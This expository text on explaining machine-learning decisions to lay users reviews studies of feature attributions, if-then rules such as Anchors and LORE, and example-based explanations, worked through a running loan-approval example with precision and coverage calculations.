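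The pilot also found problems that no choice of features would solve. People gave hearing one of the worst scores, probably because they didn't know the units. The software had split the type of phone contract into several yes-or-no features, so explanations listed a customer's contract as "not Month-to-month". A builder can avoid such phrases by merging these features before writing the explanation, but Rossberg and colleagues warn that merging makes the explanation less faithful to the model.

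Unlike the pilot, the larger study included a user test. After new ratings from about 30 people per feature, the medical model used height, weight, age, gender and haemoglobin. The comparison model used GTP and serum creatinine instead of age and weight. Fifty-nine people then rated explanations from both kinds of model on a scale from 10 to 50. The understandable versions scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 points higher for the medical data, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better. Their estimated chance of choosing the understandable version was 64.5 per cent for the phone data and about 71.5 per cent for the medical data.

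People can evidently tell the difference when the two versions are side by side, but a real user sees only one. The participants also didn't have to show that they had understood. Choosing familiar features barely reduced accuracy, but both models in each comparison had only five features. On the medical data, a model with all 24 features averaged 83 per cent, against about 75.5 per cent for either of the short ones, so cutting the list to five reduced accuracy much more than choosing familiar features did. A builder who can't accept that loss can keep the full model and work on naming and describing its features better.

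### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

Attributions helped the online workers find words that should not have counted, but it is harder to notice that a model has left something out. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions for ordinary flats were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

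People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without weights, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last flat in the experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added the same amount for every bathroom, whatever the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. All participants could see the number of bedrooms, yet those who also saw the weights corrected the price less than those who didn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. In the third, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, participants who saw the weights again corrected the price less, except when a message pointed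 out that the flat was unusual.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual flat. Their results support asking for the user's own estimate first and flagging unusual cases. They also suggest, but did not test, hiding the weights until the user asks for them. The study is indirect evidence about LIME and SHAP because it used one simple task and the weights described the whole model rather than a single prediction.

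Later work on attributions for single cases is no more encouraging. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions. None made analysts reliably more accurate than having no explanation, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by half or more. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that, across studies of understanding, some explanation formats helped people predict what an AI system would do, while others made no difference or were associated with worse predictions. A builder can't assume that a correct attribution will help people catch the model's errors.

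### Reading contributions as causes

Suppose the applicant reads that her time in the job contributed −8 and wonders whether to wait a year before reapplying. The −8 reflects how she differs from the average applicant now. Another year would add 2 points, but she can't work that out from the −8 alone. In a model that gave no credit until the fifth year, another year would add nothing.

More information may not correct this mistake. After some participants had made it, Xuan and colleagues showed the attribution on one screen with a counterfactual and the response curves, which together contained all the answers. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they liked best and either ignore the others or treat them as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation didn't reliably correct them either, because it never told them what was wrong with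 their first reading.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that explains why the current explanation can't answer a user's question and then supplies one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognize unsupported conclusions, both from attributions and from curves. It mentions only the limit that matters for the question, since a list of every assumption would overwhelm people. A printed letter can include a similar note, such as "These figures compare you with the average applicant. They do not show how much your score would change", followed by changes that would reverse the decision.

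A correct account of how the model responds may still be wrong about the world. If the applicant stays in her job for another year, her pay may rise too, and her score will then go up by more than 2. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) examines when the effect of changing one input and holding the rest constant can be interpreted as causal, and warns of the risk when the data omit relevant variables. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations, and that a causal interpretation requires assumptions about how the data came about.

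*FADO* (2026) tries to estimate directly how much the outcome would change on average if someone altered each feature. It trains a neural network to do this using many simulated datasets with known causes. The paper also applies SHAP to data from a real marketing experiment, where SHAP highlighted a feature that was excellent for prediction but useless as advice because it leaked the outcome. FADO estimates average effects in the world, so it can't explain why a model refused one person. A user may need both kinds of explanation, under separate headings.

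### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures such as feature agreement, which is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. In the loan table, the top two features are income and years in the job for the average applicant, but income and debt for the approved one, so feature agreement is one half.

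They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95 per cent of their top patches when explaining images, so methods do not always disagree. Random sampling probably does not explain the disagreement, because the researchers used either enough samples for the results to settle or far more than the usual number.

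When data scientists had to choose between conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of their responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which explanation is right, because the methods answer different questions. This is true of the loan table, but explanations can also conflict because a method approximates the model poorly. A builder should first check that both methods use the same reference and treat absent features the same way, then test any remaining conflict by changing the disputed features and running the model.

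*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a different remedy, training the model so that explanation methods agree more. Users then see fewer contradictory reasons, though two methods can agree and both be wrong. If the order of two features depends on a choice that could reasonably go either way, leaving them unranked is more honest. The applicant could read that low income counted most, and that her debt and short time in the job also counted.

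### Where in the picture, but not what

A highlight on an image marks a place. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No set of highlighted patches can explain that label, because the brown tint covers the whole photograph.

Highlights work better when the reason is an object in one spot. The same researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier on photographs in which every wolf and no husky stood in snow. Before seeing LIME's highlights, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible reason for the classifier's answers, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted it. But all of the students had taken a machine learning course, and even their correct answer went slightly beyond the evidence, because the classifier responded to snow or to any light background at the bottom of the picture, and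 a highlighted patch of snow doesn't show which.

The low accuracy in the heatmap study by Labarta and colleagues suggests that lay users have more trouble. In that study, colours designed for people with colour vision deficiency did not close the gaps in confidence and effort between visually impaired participants and the rest, and sometimes widened them. Better colours make a region easier to see, but users still have to guess what about the region affected the decision.

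To find out, the builder has to change the content of the picture, not just cover parts of it. The Causal Concept Effect method compares a classifier's predictions with and without a concept. In the wolf pictures, the builder could replace the snow with pale sand. If the classifier still predicts "wolf", the caption under the highlight should read "light background", not "snow".

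## Explaining with if-then rules

An if-then rule states the conditions under which it holds, so people can check whether it applies to them. A feature attribution explains the decision for one applicant but doesn't show whether the same reasons apply to the next. Given the rule "if income is 40 or less, debt is 10 or more and time in the job is under five years, the model refuses", anyone can compare their own figures with the thresholds without doing arithmetic. Such rules are hard to build because they must be short enough to read, cover more than a handful of people and still be true of the model.

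### Single rules, sets, lists and trees

A single rule explains one decision and others like it. Describing the whole model takes several rules, and the builder has to decide how to combine them.

In a rule set, each rule stands alone and the order doesn't matter. This small set for the loan model contains two rules, neither of which has exceptions:

| Income | Debt | Years in the job | Decision |
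|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 10 or more | Under 5 | Refuse |
| 40 or more | 10 or less | 5 or more | Approve |
| Any other combination | | | No rule applies |

An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and four years in the job falls in the last row, although the model approves her. Rule sets can have gaps like this, and their rules can conflict. If the builder shortens the first rule to "income 40 or less and debt 10 or more: refuse", an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and six years in the job matches both rules. The model scores her at 32 and approves her.

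A rule list settles such conflicts by its order. The reader starts at the top and takes the first rule that matches, so this applicant gets the right answer if the approval rule comes first. But readers then can't interpret the refusal rule by itself, because it applies only to people who don't match the rule above it.

A decision tree leads every applicant through a series of questions to exactly one decision, so there are no gaps or conflicts. Each path from the first question to a decision is also an if-then rule, which makes trees a convenient source of rules for single cases.

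### Short, broad and exact

Suppose the bank has records of 200 past applicants, 60 of whom the model refused. Twenty of the 200 had an income of at most 40 and a debt of at least 10, and the model refused 18 of those 20. For the rule "income at most 40 and debt at least 10: refuse", this gives:

- precision, the share of matching cases that get the stated output: 18 ÷ 20 = 90 per cent
- coverage, the share of all cases that match the rule: 20 ÷ 200 = 10 per cent

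Of the 20 applicants, only the two who were approved have five or more years in the job, so adding the condition "under five years in the job" removes them. The longer rule matches 18 people, all of whom the model refused, so its precision is 100 per cent and its coverage 9 per cent. But the reader has one more condition to check, and the rule applies to slightly fewer people.

That is an easy improvement, and the shorter rule is worse than its 90 per cent accuracy suggests. It is right about everyone with under five years in the job and wrong about everyone with more, so a long-serving employee who reads that it is "90 per cent accurate" will be badly misled. A builder should therefore check who the exceptions are as well as how many there are.

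Precision also depends on which people are in the records. At another bank, ten of the 20 matching applicants might be long-serving employees whom the model approved. The same rule would then have a precision of 50 per cent, even though the model is the same.

### How Anchors finds a rule

The best-known method for finding a rule for a single case comes from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the researchers who introduced LIME. Like LIME, it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. For the refused applicant, the basic search could go like this:

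1. Start with an empty rule, which matches everyone. Its precision is 30 per cent, because the model refused 60 of 200.
2. List conditions that are true of the applicant and try adding each one. Suppose "income at most 40" has a precision of 70 per cent, "debt at least 10" has 65 and "under five years in the job" has 50.
3. Keep the best candidate and compare it with a target, commonly 95 per cent. "Income at most 40" falls short.
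4. Add a second condition. The best choice is "debt at least 10", which raises the precision to 90 per cent.
5. This is still too low, so add "under five years in the job". The precision reaches 100 per cent and the search stops.

The method estimates each rule's precision by sampling. It fixes the features named in the rule, fills in the rest from real records and runs the model on the result. A small sample can be misleading, because a rule that is right only 90 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of being right 18 times in a row (0.9 to the power of 18). Even by the simplest calculation, it takes 59 correct cases in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the precision is at least 95 per cent. The formula proves that the loan rule has no exceptions, but a builder with a neural network has no such proof.

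Anchors therefore keeps sampling until it is clear whether a rule meets this requirement:

probability that (precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the precision target and δ is the accepted risk of error, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 5 per cent. To save effort, the method samples mainly from the leading candidate and its strongest rival, and stops when the leader is clearly ahead or the two are nearly equal. *MAnchors* (2025), a faster version that reuses rules, also looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet the requirement.

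The five-step search can't reverse an early choice that turns out badly. The full method avoids this by keeping ten candidates at each stage and returning the qualifying rule with the greatest coverage. For text, the default software looks for the shortest rule instead. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains that measuring coverage takes a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts that may not be available. Shorter rules usually cover more cases, but a single condition such as "income between 39 and 41" may match hardly anyone.

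*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes a forerunner of the method, also uses length to represent the effort a rule demands of its reader.

### Exact rules can be very narrow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three kinds of model and three datasets, covering incomes, loans and released prisoners. Average precision on new cases was between 93 and just under 100 per cent. Coverage ranged from 1 per cent for a neural network that predicted rearrest to 29 per cent for one loan model.

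Accepting more exceptions can make the rules broader. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared Anchors with another method of extracting rules from models made up of many decision trees. On the most complex models, the other method had greater coverage on every dataset where it could run, but its precision was mostly between 80 and 90 per cent, while Anchors stayed above its 95 per cent target.

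A builder can also show several narrow rules. For one model that predicted rearrest, the average anchor covered under 5 per cent of cases, but a set of ten, chosen to cover as many cases as possible, covered about half. Two anchors can give conflicting answers for the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, but suggest warning the user if it happens and perhaps raising the precision target.

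Cases close to the model's dividing line are the hardest to explain with a rule. One man's predicted chance of earning over $50,000 was 57 per cent, and almost any change to his details would have reversed the prediction. The anchor rule for his prediction had nine conditions, including his country, race, age band and occupation. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the decision was close, and it would be kinder to say so directly.

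### Reading rules off a tree

To make a surrogate tree, the builder collects many inputs, runs the complex model on them and fits the tree to the model's outputs, not to what later happened to the applicants. The fitting program picks the question that best separates approvals from refusals, then does the same within each branch until it reaches a set depth or has nothing left to separate. Finally, the builder compares the tree's outputs with the model's on new cases.

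Even the simple loan model is hard to represent as a tree. Its dividing line depends on all three features together, while an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time. The tree has to approximate a sloped line with steps, and each extra step makes it more faithful to the model but harder to read.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, a method that fits a small decision tree around one case. LORE copies the case, mixes and changes the copies' features, and keeps the versions most similar to the original. Half of the search is for versions that get the same decision and half for versions that get the opposite one, so that the tree can show where the decision changes. The path that the case follows through the tree becomes the rule. Paths to the opposite decision become contrasting rules, and LORE reports those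 for which the case fails the fewest conditions.

Around the refused applicant, such a tree might give the rule "if debt is over 6, income is under 48 and time in the job is under five years, refuse". The contrasting rules would say that the model approves if her debt is 6 or less, if her income is 48 or more, or if she has been in the job for at least five years. Each of these changes would bring her score to exactly 30. But the rule is wrong for someone with an income of 46, a debt of 7 and one year in the job, whom the model approves with a score of 34. The tree only imitates the model, so the builder should run the model on every change the explanation suggests.

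Guidotti and colleagues compared these local trees with a single tree for the whole model. On German credit data, the local trees scored 0.99 out of 1 for imitating the model, and the single tree scored 0.57. This comparison favours LORE, because each tree was scored on the cases used to build it, and similar cases are easier to imitate. The local trees agreed with the model on the person whose case was being explained 93 per cent of the time, and the single tree did so 88 per cent of the time, which is a fairer comparison. In data on criminal defendants, the local trees were also much smaller, with an average depth of about 5 compared with 12.

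### What slows readers down

Two online experiments measured how the length and structure of a rule set affect people who have to use it. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people and analysed data from 452 of them. Participants saw rules about what an alien likes to eat or which medicine it needs, some observations about the alien, and a recommendation. They had to say whether the recommendation fitted the rules. The rules were about aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

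In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people and analysed responses from 367. They added two tasks. In one, participants predicted the recommendation. In the other, they said whether changing one observation would affect whether the recommendation was right. The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added to the time taken to answer correctly. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

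| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Concepts written out in the rule instead of defined separately | 11.8 to 15.3 fewer | 7.9 to 13.0 fewer |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |

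New concepts slowed readers more than extra lines did, and defining the concepts separately slowed them further. Suppose a loan explanation first defines a "stretched" applicant as one with an income of 40 or less and a debt of 10 or more, then states that the model refuses stretched applicants with under five years in the job. These results suggest that it is better to write out all three conditions in one line. The researchers had expected separate definitions to help, but they suspect that the definitions made it harder to scan for the relevant line.

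The changes had little effect on accuracy in either experiment, but participants in both were told to put accuracy before speed, and those who failed the practice questions were excluded. The larger study excluded well over half of its recruits. An applicant who would have failed the practice questions may answer wrongly, rather than more slowly, when given a longer rule.

The kind of question did affect accuracy. In the part of the study about length, the odds of answering correctly were only about a fifth to a quarter as high for questions about a changed observation as for questions about predicting a recommendation. Applicants who want to know what would happen if they paid off some debt are asking the harder kind of question.

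Layout also affects how easily people can use rules. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, trees with two branches at each question, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules, which combine several features in one condition. The oblique rule "If income − 2 × debt + 2 × years is under 30, refuse" describes the loan model completely. People solved problems more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats, and voted tables the easiest to use. A table with one column for each feature is therefore worth trying when several rules use the same few features.

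### What readers add to a rule

Reading a rule correctly also means recognising what can't be inferred from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people in Britain, 79 per cent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation of a model that predicted the risk of a disease. For each kind, they judged one claim that the explanation settled and one that it didn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

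One of the explanations was the model itself, which half of the participants saw as a decision-tree diagram and half as an equation. Only 50 per cent judged the first claim about it correctly, and fewer than 39 per cent recognized that they couldn't judge the second. People who wrongly thought they could judge the second claim were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't.

People were no less likely to read too much into the explanations they found easiest to read. With a chart of how two features affected the prediction, 85 per cent correctly judged the claim that the chart gave enough information to settle, but they recognized the chart's limits significantly less often than they did with a counterfactual. The study didn't test single if-then rules, so it is only indirect evidence about them, but it suggests that making a rule easier to read won't by itself stop people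 from reading too much into it.

Users who see a single rule can easily apply it to people it doesn't cover. They may take "if these conditions hold, the model refuses" to mean "if they don't hold, the model approves". In the bank's records, the model also refused 42 of the 182 applicants who don't match the three-condition rule.

The refused applicant can make the rule no longer apply to her in three ways, each of which breaks one condition. If she earns 41, her score is 23. If she reduces her debt to 9, it is 24. If she waits until she has been in the job for five years, it is exactly 30 and she gets the loan. She can't tell from the rule that only the last change would alter the decision.

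In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue that contrasting rules state the boundary between two outcomes, which people have to infer when they are given examples. This is an advantage when the rules cover both sides of the boundary. A single rule shows only where its own coverage ends, and most people just outside it may get the same decision as those inside.

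A sentence after the rule can help: "If you don't meet all of these conditions, you can't use this rule to predict what the model would decide." Participants in the *Anchors* user study mostly answered "I don't know" when no rule applied, but they were machine-learning students, and the researchers had told them to give that answer unless they were very confident.

### Editing a rule for its reader

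The easiest conditions to remove are the redundant ones. A path through a tree may include "income 60 or less" and later "income 40 or less", and only the second matters. The builder can then try dropping each remaining condition and measure the precision again on new cases. If the new exceptions have something in common, as the long-serving employees do in the loan records, the trimming has gone too far and the builder should restore the dropped condition.

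When a table or tree contains many rules, the reader needs help to find the relevant one. The builder can highlight the conditions that apply and grey out the rest, as the EUCA participants wanted, and can also put the person's figures beside the limits: "Your income: 40. This rule covers incomes of 40 or less." Both alien experiments used blue for conditions and orange for outcomes after people in early trials found this easier to follow, though neither study measured the effect of the colours.

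Highlighting can also make the rule look like a complete account of the model. To check for this, the builder can ask readers what the model would decide for someone with an income of 45 and the same debt and time in the job. The correct answer is that they can't tell from the rule. If readers confidently answer "approve", the display should state more clearly whom the rule covers.

Thresholds need exact wording. The loan rule is correct with "under five years", but "five years or less" makes it wrong for an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and five years in the job, who scores 30. Rounding a limit from 40.4 to 40 also changes who matches the rule, so the builder has to measure precision and coverage again.

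The thresholds in a rule may not come from the model. The Alan Turing Institute warns in its notes on Anchors that the method has to divide numbers into bands, which can create arbitrary limits. In the loan model, for example, raising income from 40 to 41 has the same effect as raising it from 39 to 40. Readers may mistake the threshold for a target and plan to earn 41, so the explanation could add, "An income just above 40 does not guarantee approval."

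Some lay users mistake learned rules for instructions that people programmed, so the wording of a rule also matters. "The model refused all 18 past applicants who matched these conditions" is less likely to give that impression than "The bank refuses applicants who...", and it shows how many past cases support the rule.

A rule alone may not explain enough to someone who expected a different outcome. In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) wrote texts that first acknowledged a likely expectation and then explained why the tree had decided otherwise. For the loan applicant, such a text could read: "Most applicants get a loan, 140 out of 200 in our records. But the model refused everyone with an income of 40 or less, a debt of 10 or more and under five years in the job." People generally preferred explanations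 with this kind of contrast, and valued them most when the decision was not the one they expected. These results reflect opinions, not tests of understanding. The researchers also inferred the expectations from background information and do not claim that they matched what users expected. A contrast with something the user never expected only makes the text longer, so a builder should ask a few users what decision they expect before writing the contrast.

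## Explaining with example cases

An example explanation leaves out the conditions that a rule states, so the user has to infer them from other cases. The refused loan applicant could see these two neighbours:

| | Income | Debt | Years in the job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 10 | 1 | 22 | Refused |
| First neighbour | 42 | 10 | 2 | 26 | Refused |
| Second neighbour | 42 | 7 | 2 | 32 | Approved |

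Most example explanations would omit the scores. The neighbours have the same income and time in the job, so only debt can explain why the model refused one and approved the other. The user has to notice this herself. She may then wrongly conclude that a debt of 7 would get her a loan too. Her income and time in the job are lower than the second neighbour's, and her score would be 28.

### Finding the nearest case

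Builders usually choose the nearest neighbour, the past case at the smallest distance from the one being explained. A simple distance adds up the differences in all the features, but the result depends on the units. With money in dollars, the first neighbour is 2,001 units from the applicant (2,000 dollars of income and one year). Someone with the same income and debt as the applicant but nine years in the job is 8 units away. That person therefore counts as nearer, even though the model scores them at 38 and approves their loan, the opposite of the applicant's outcome.

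The standard remedy is to divide each difference by how much the feature typically varies. If income typically varies by 10 thousand and time in the job by four years, the first neighbour is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 away and the long-serving employee is 2 away.

This treats all features as equally important, but the model doesn't. The builder can multiply each difference by that feature's effect on the output. In the loan model, a thousand of debt or a year in the job counts twice as much as a thousand of income, so the first neighbour is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 away and the second is 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 away. Two applicants' scores can't differ by more than this distance. The applicant is 8 points short of approval, so the model must also refuse everyone less than 8 away from her. Neural networks have no such simple weights, but the paired systems that Keane and Kenny surveyed can work similarly. One version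 multiplies the network's internal signals for an image by the weights the network gives them, then retrieves the training images with the most similar results.

Distance also doesn't show whether a neighbour is better or worse off than the applicant. The first neighbour earns more than the applicant, has been in her job longer and owes the same, yet the model refused her. Anyone who assumes that income and time in the job help can see that the two refusals are consistent. Another refused applicant, with an income of 38, a debt of 11 and one year in the job, is also 4 away. But she is worse off than the applicant, so her refusal is no evidence of whether the applicant should have got a loan.

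A builder can therefore explain a decision with a case that lies between the applicant's and the line dividing one outcome from the other. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that tested such cases in three settings. People preferred them for decisions about admitting patients with bronchiolitis to hospital, but not for predicting whether drinkers were over the legal limit. The experimenters suspected that the bronchiolitis decisions were complex enough for people to need the help.

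### Typical cases and the people they leave out

A prototype is a case chosen to represent a group. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argued that prototypes alone rarely capture complex data, and that people also need to see "criticisms", the cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, finds both. As Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk also called *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, sets out, it picks prototypes that give this formula the highest value:

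2 ÷ (n × m) × (similarity of all cases to the prototypes) − 1 ÷ m² × (similarity of the prototypes to one another)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number of prototypes, and each bracket is a sum over all pairs. The first part rewards prototypes that resemble many cases, and the second penalizes prototypes that repeat each other.

Suppose the 60 applicants the bank's model refused fall into three groups: 36 with low incomes and small debts, 18 with low incomes and large debts, and 6 with high incomes and very large debts. For simplicity, let the similarity between two applicants be 1 if they are in the same group and 0 if they are not.

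1. A single prototype from the largest group gives 2 × 36 ÷ 60 − 1 = 0.2. One from either of the other groups gives less.
2. Adding a prototype from the group of 18 raises the value to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A second one from the largest group would have left it at 0.2.
3. The best third prototype comes from the largest group again, and raises the value to 0.44.
4. To find criticisms, the method takes each case's average similarity to all the cases and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. For the high earners this is 6 ÷ 60 − 0 = 0.1. For the other two groups it is about −0.07 and −0.03. The high earners have the largest gap, so the criticism is one of them, perhaps someone with an income of 70, a debt of 25 and three years in the job.

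In practice, similarity decreases gradually with distance, and another term keeps the criticisms different from one another. The method describes whatever cases it is given, so to explain the model, the builder has to group them by the model's decisions, as here.

Someone who saw only the prototypes would conclude that the model refuses people with low incomes. The criticism corrects this by showing that a high income does not guarantee approval. A near neighbour with the opposite outcome can show where refusals end and approvals begin, which neither prototypes nor criticisms do. Users also need to know what a prototype stands for, since most of the EUCA participants took the typical example for just another similar one. A caption such as "36 of the 60 refused applicants resemble this person" would help.

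There is little evidence that criticisms improve understanding. In the pilot study that Jitkrittum reproduces, people sorted pictures of animals into groups. They were right 87.5 per cent of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone and about 55 per cent with randomly chosen pictures. But only four people took part, and they were faster with prototypes alone.

A larger experiment suggests that typical cases can be better than near ones for spotting a model's mistakes. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know. A neural network had misclassified half of them. Beside each digit, participants saw three training images of the digit the network had predicted. One group saw the nearest neighbours, while the other saw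 images close to a prototype, the pixel-by-pixel median of all images of the predicted digit. The researchers measured closeness only in the regions most important for recognizing the digit.

Both groups rated the correctness of the network's right answers at about 4.3 out of 5. But the group with typical images rated the network's mistakes lower, at 2.49 compared with 2.83 in the other group. The group with typical images was also faster, taking 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. They didn't find the images more helpful or trust the system more or less.

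This is probably because the examples most similar to a badly written digit are also badly written, which makes the mistake look reasonable. Typical images make the mistake obvious. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) had already reported, from two experiments with 349 people, that similar cases made a classifier's errors seem more correct. The result may not carry over to loans, because a digit has one standard shape, while lenders refuse loans for several different reasons.

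*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared typical and contrasting examples among 1,150 players of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program guesses what the player is drawing. Some players saw typical drawings of the object they had been asked to draw, such as an avocado, taken from the drawings the program had learned from. Others saw contrasting examples that looked like their own drawing. When the program failed to guess, players who saw the typical drawings felt that they understood it better and thought it more capable. The contrasting examples didn't always improve players' opinion of the program, possibly because they exposed its limitations. That could be a reason to use them, since a failure shouldn't raise users' opinion of a program. The study measured how well players felt they understood the program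 and didn't test whether they could predict its guesses.

### From a neighbour to a worked example

The loan applicant's second neighbour becomes much more informative if the explanation changes her into the applicant one feature at a time:

| | Income | Debt | Years in the job | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second neighbour, approved | 42 | 7 | 2 | | 32 |
| Lower the income by 2 | 40 | 7 | 2 | −2 | 30 |
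| Raise the debt by 3 | 40 | 10 | 2 | −6 | 24 |
| Take off one year in the job | 40 | 10 | 1 | −2 | 22 |

The user no longer has to guess that debt mattered most, because she can see that it accounts for 6 of the 10 points between the two applicants. She can also work out how many points a unit of each feature is worth, and so predict the decision for the applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and four years in the job. She could not predict this decision from the rule or from a neighbour alone. Starting from the second neighbour's 32 points, the applicant's income adds 8, her debt subtracts 10 and her time in the job adds 4. The total is 34, so she would be approved.

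The builder should draw attention to the size of each change rather than the step at which the decision flips, which depends on the order of the changes. In the order above, debt looks decisive because raising it takes the score below 30. If time in the job were cut by a year before debt was raised, that cut would take the score to 28, and time in the job would look decisive instead.

The adjusted case resembles a worked example used in teaching. It includes the steps that a bare case lacks, although it starts from somebody else's answer and leaves out why the bank cares about debt. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 55 studies and found that worked examples improved results by about half a standard deviation. We can't assume an effect of that size for loan decisions, but the teaching research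 offers some ideas for designing the explanations.

MIT's *Worked Examples*, a guide for its teachers, recommends varying the examples by using problems that look different but rest on the same principle, so that learners don't just memorize a solution. An applicant could see a second approved case with an income of 48 and the same debt and time in the job as hers, which needs only one step, from 30 down to 22. The guide also suggests leaving out more of the steps as learners improve. After a few cases, a trainee loan officer could fill in the last adjustment herself. Full examples can hold back people who already know the task, so experienced staff should be able to hide the steps.

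The MIT guide recommends asking learners to explain each step to themselves, but Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when they came with such prompts. A builder who wants to add a question like "Why did the score fall here?" should test the explanation with and without it.

### Adjusting along the model's own predictions

The loan adjustments are easy because a thousand of debt always costs two points. In most models, the effect of a feature varies from case to case, so a fixed amount per feature gives the wrong answer when the two cases are far apart. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, take a method from property valuation and adapt it to such models. Valuers estimate a price from "comparables", which are similar properties with known prices, and add or subtract money for each difference. Zhang and colleagues take the amounts from the AI model:

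1. Start with a real house and its sale price.
2. Change a feature to match the house being valued, and use the model's predictions to work out how much the price should change.
3. Repeat until all the features match.
4. Do the same with any other comparables, then average the adjusted prices, giving more weight to the most similar houses.

The software fits a path of straight segments to the model's predictions between the two houses. The path should follow the predictions closely, change few features at a time, change each feature only once, avoid reversals and have steps of even size. A tidier path follows the predictions less closely, so the builder has to decide how much weight to give each aim.

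In one example, a comparable property sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet subtracts $76,800, improving its condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800, and moving it 0.05 miles closer to the city centre adds $44,800. The adjusted price is about $571,000. A second comparable property comes to $662,300 after adjustments, and the weighted average is $620,200.

A reader may well doubt that 80 metres are worth $44,800, and an advantage of the display is that readers can spot such a step. The average is also far above the model's prediction of $504,600 for the house, partly because the adjustments start from real sale prices and the model had priced both comparables too low. The steps are therefore a better explanation of how to estimate the price than of why the model made its prediction.

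Zhang and colleagues compared their stepwise method with unadjusted comparables, comparables with a single linear formula fitted through them, and comparables adjusted using LIME's local formulas. In computer tests on data about houses, salaries, energy use, cancer drugs and crops, the stepwise method came closest to both the true values and the model's predictions.

They then recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each participant used one of the four explanations and saw one to four comparables per case. After practising with feedback, participants gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value. The stepwise group's ranges were significantly narrower than the other groups', and their midpoints were closer to the true values. The stepwise group also did better on a measure that rewards accuracy and narrowness together.

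Two comparables were better than one on every measure. Adding a third did not clearly improve results further, and errors rose again with a fourth, so two or three is a sensible number to show.

The four groups didn't clearly differ in how easy they found their explanations. In earlier sessions with 25 students, several found the full steps overwhelming, and participants usually kept them hidden. One stopped opening them after a few practice cases convinced him that the adjusted prices were sound.

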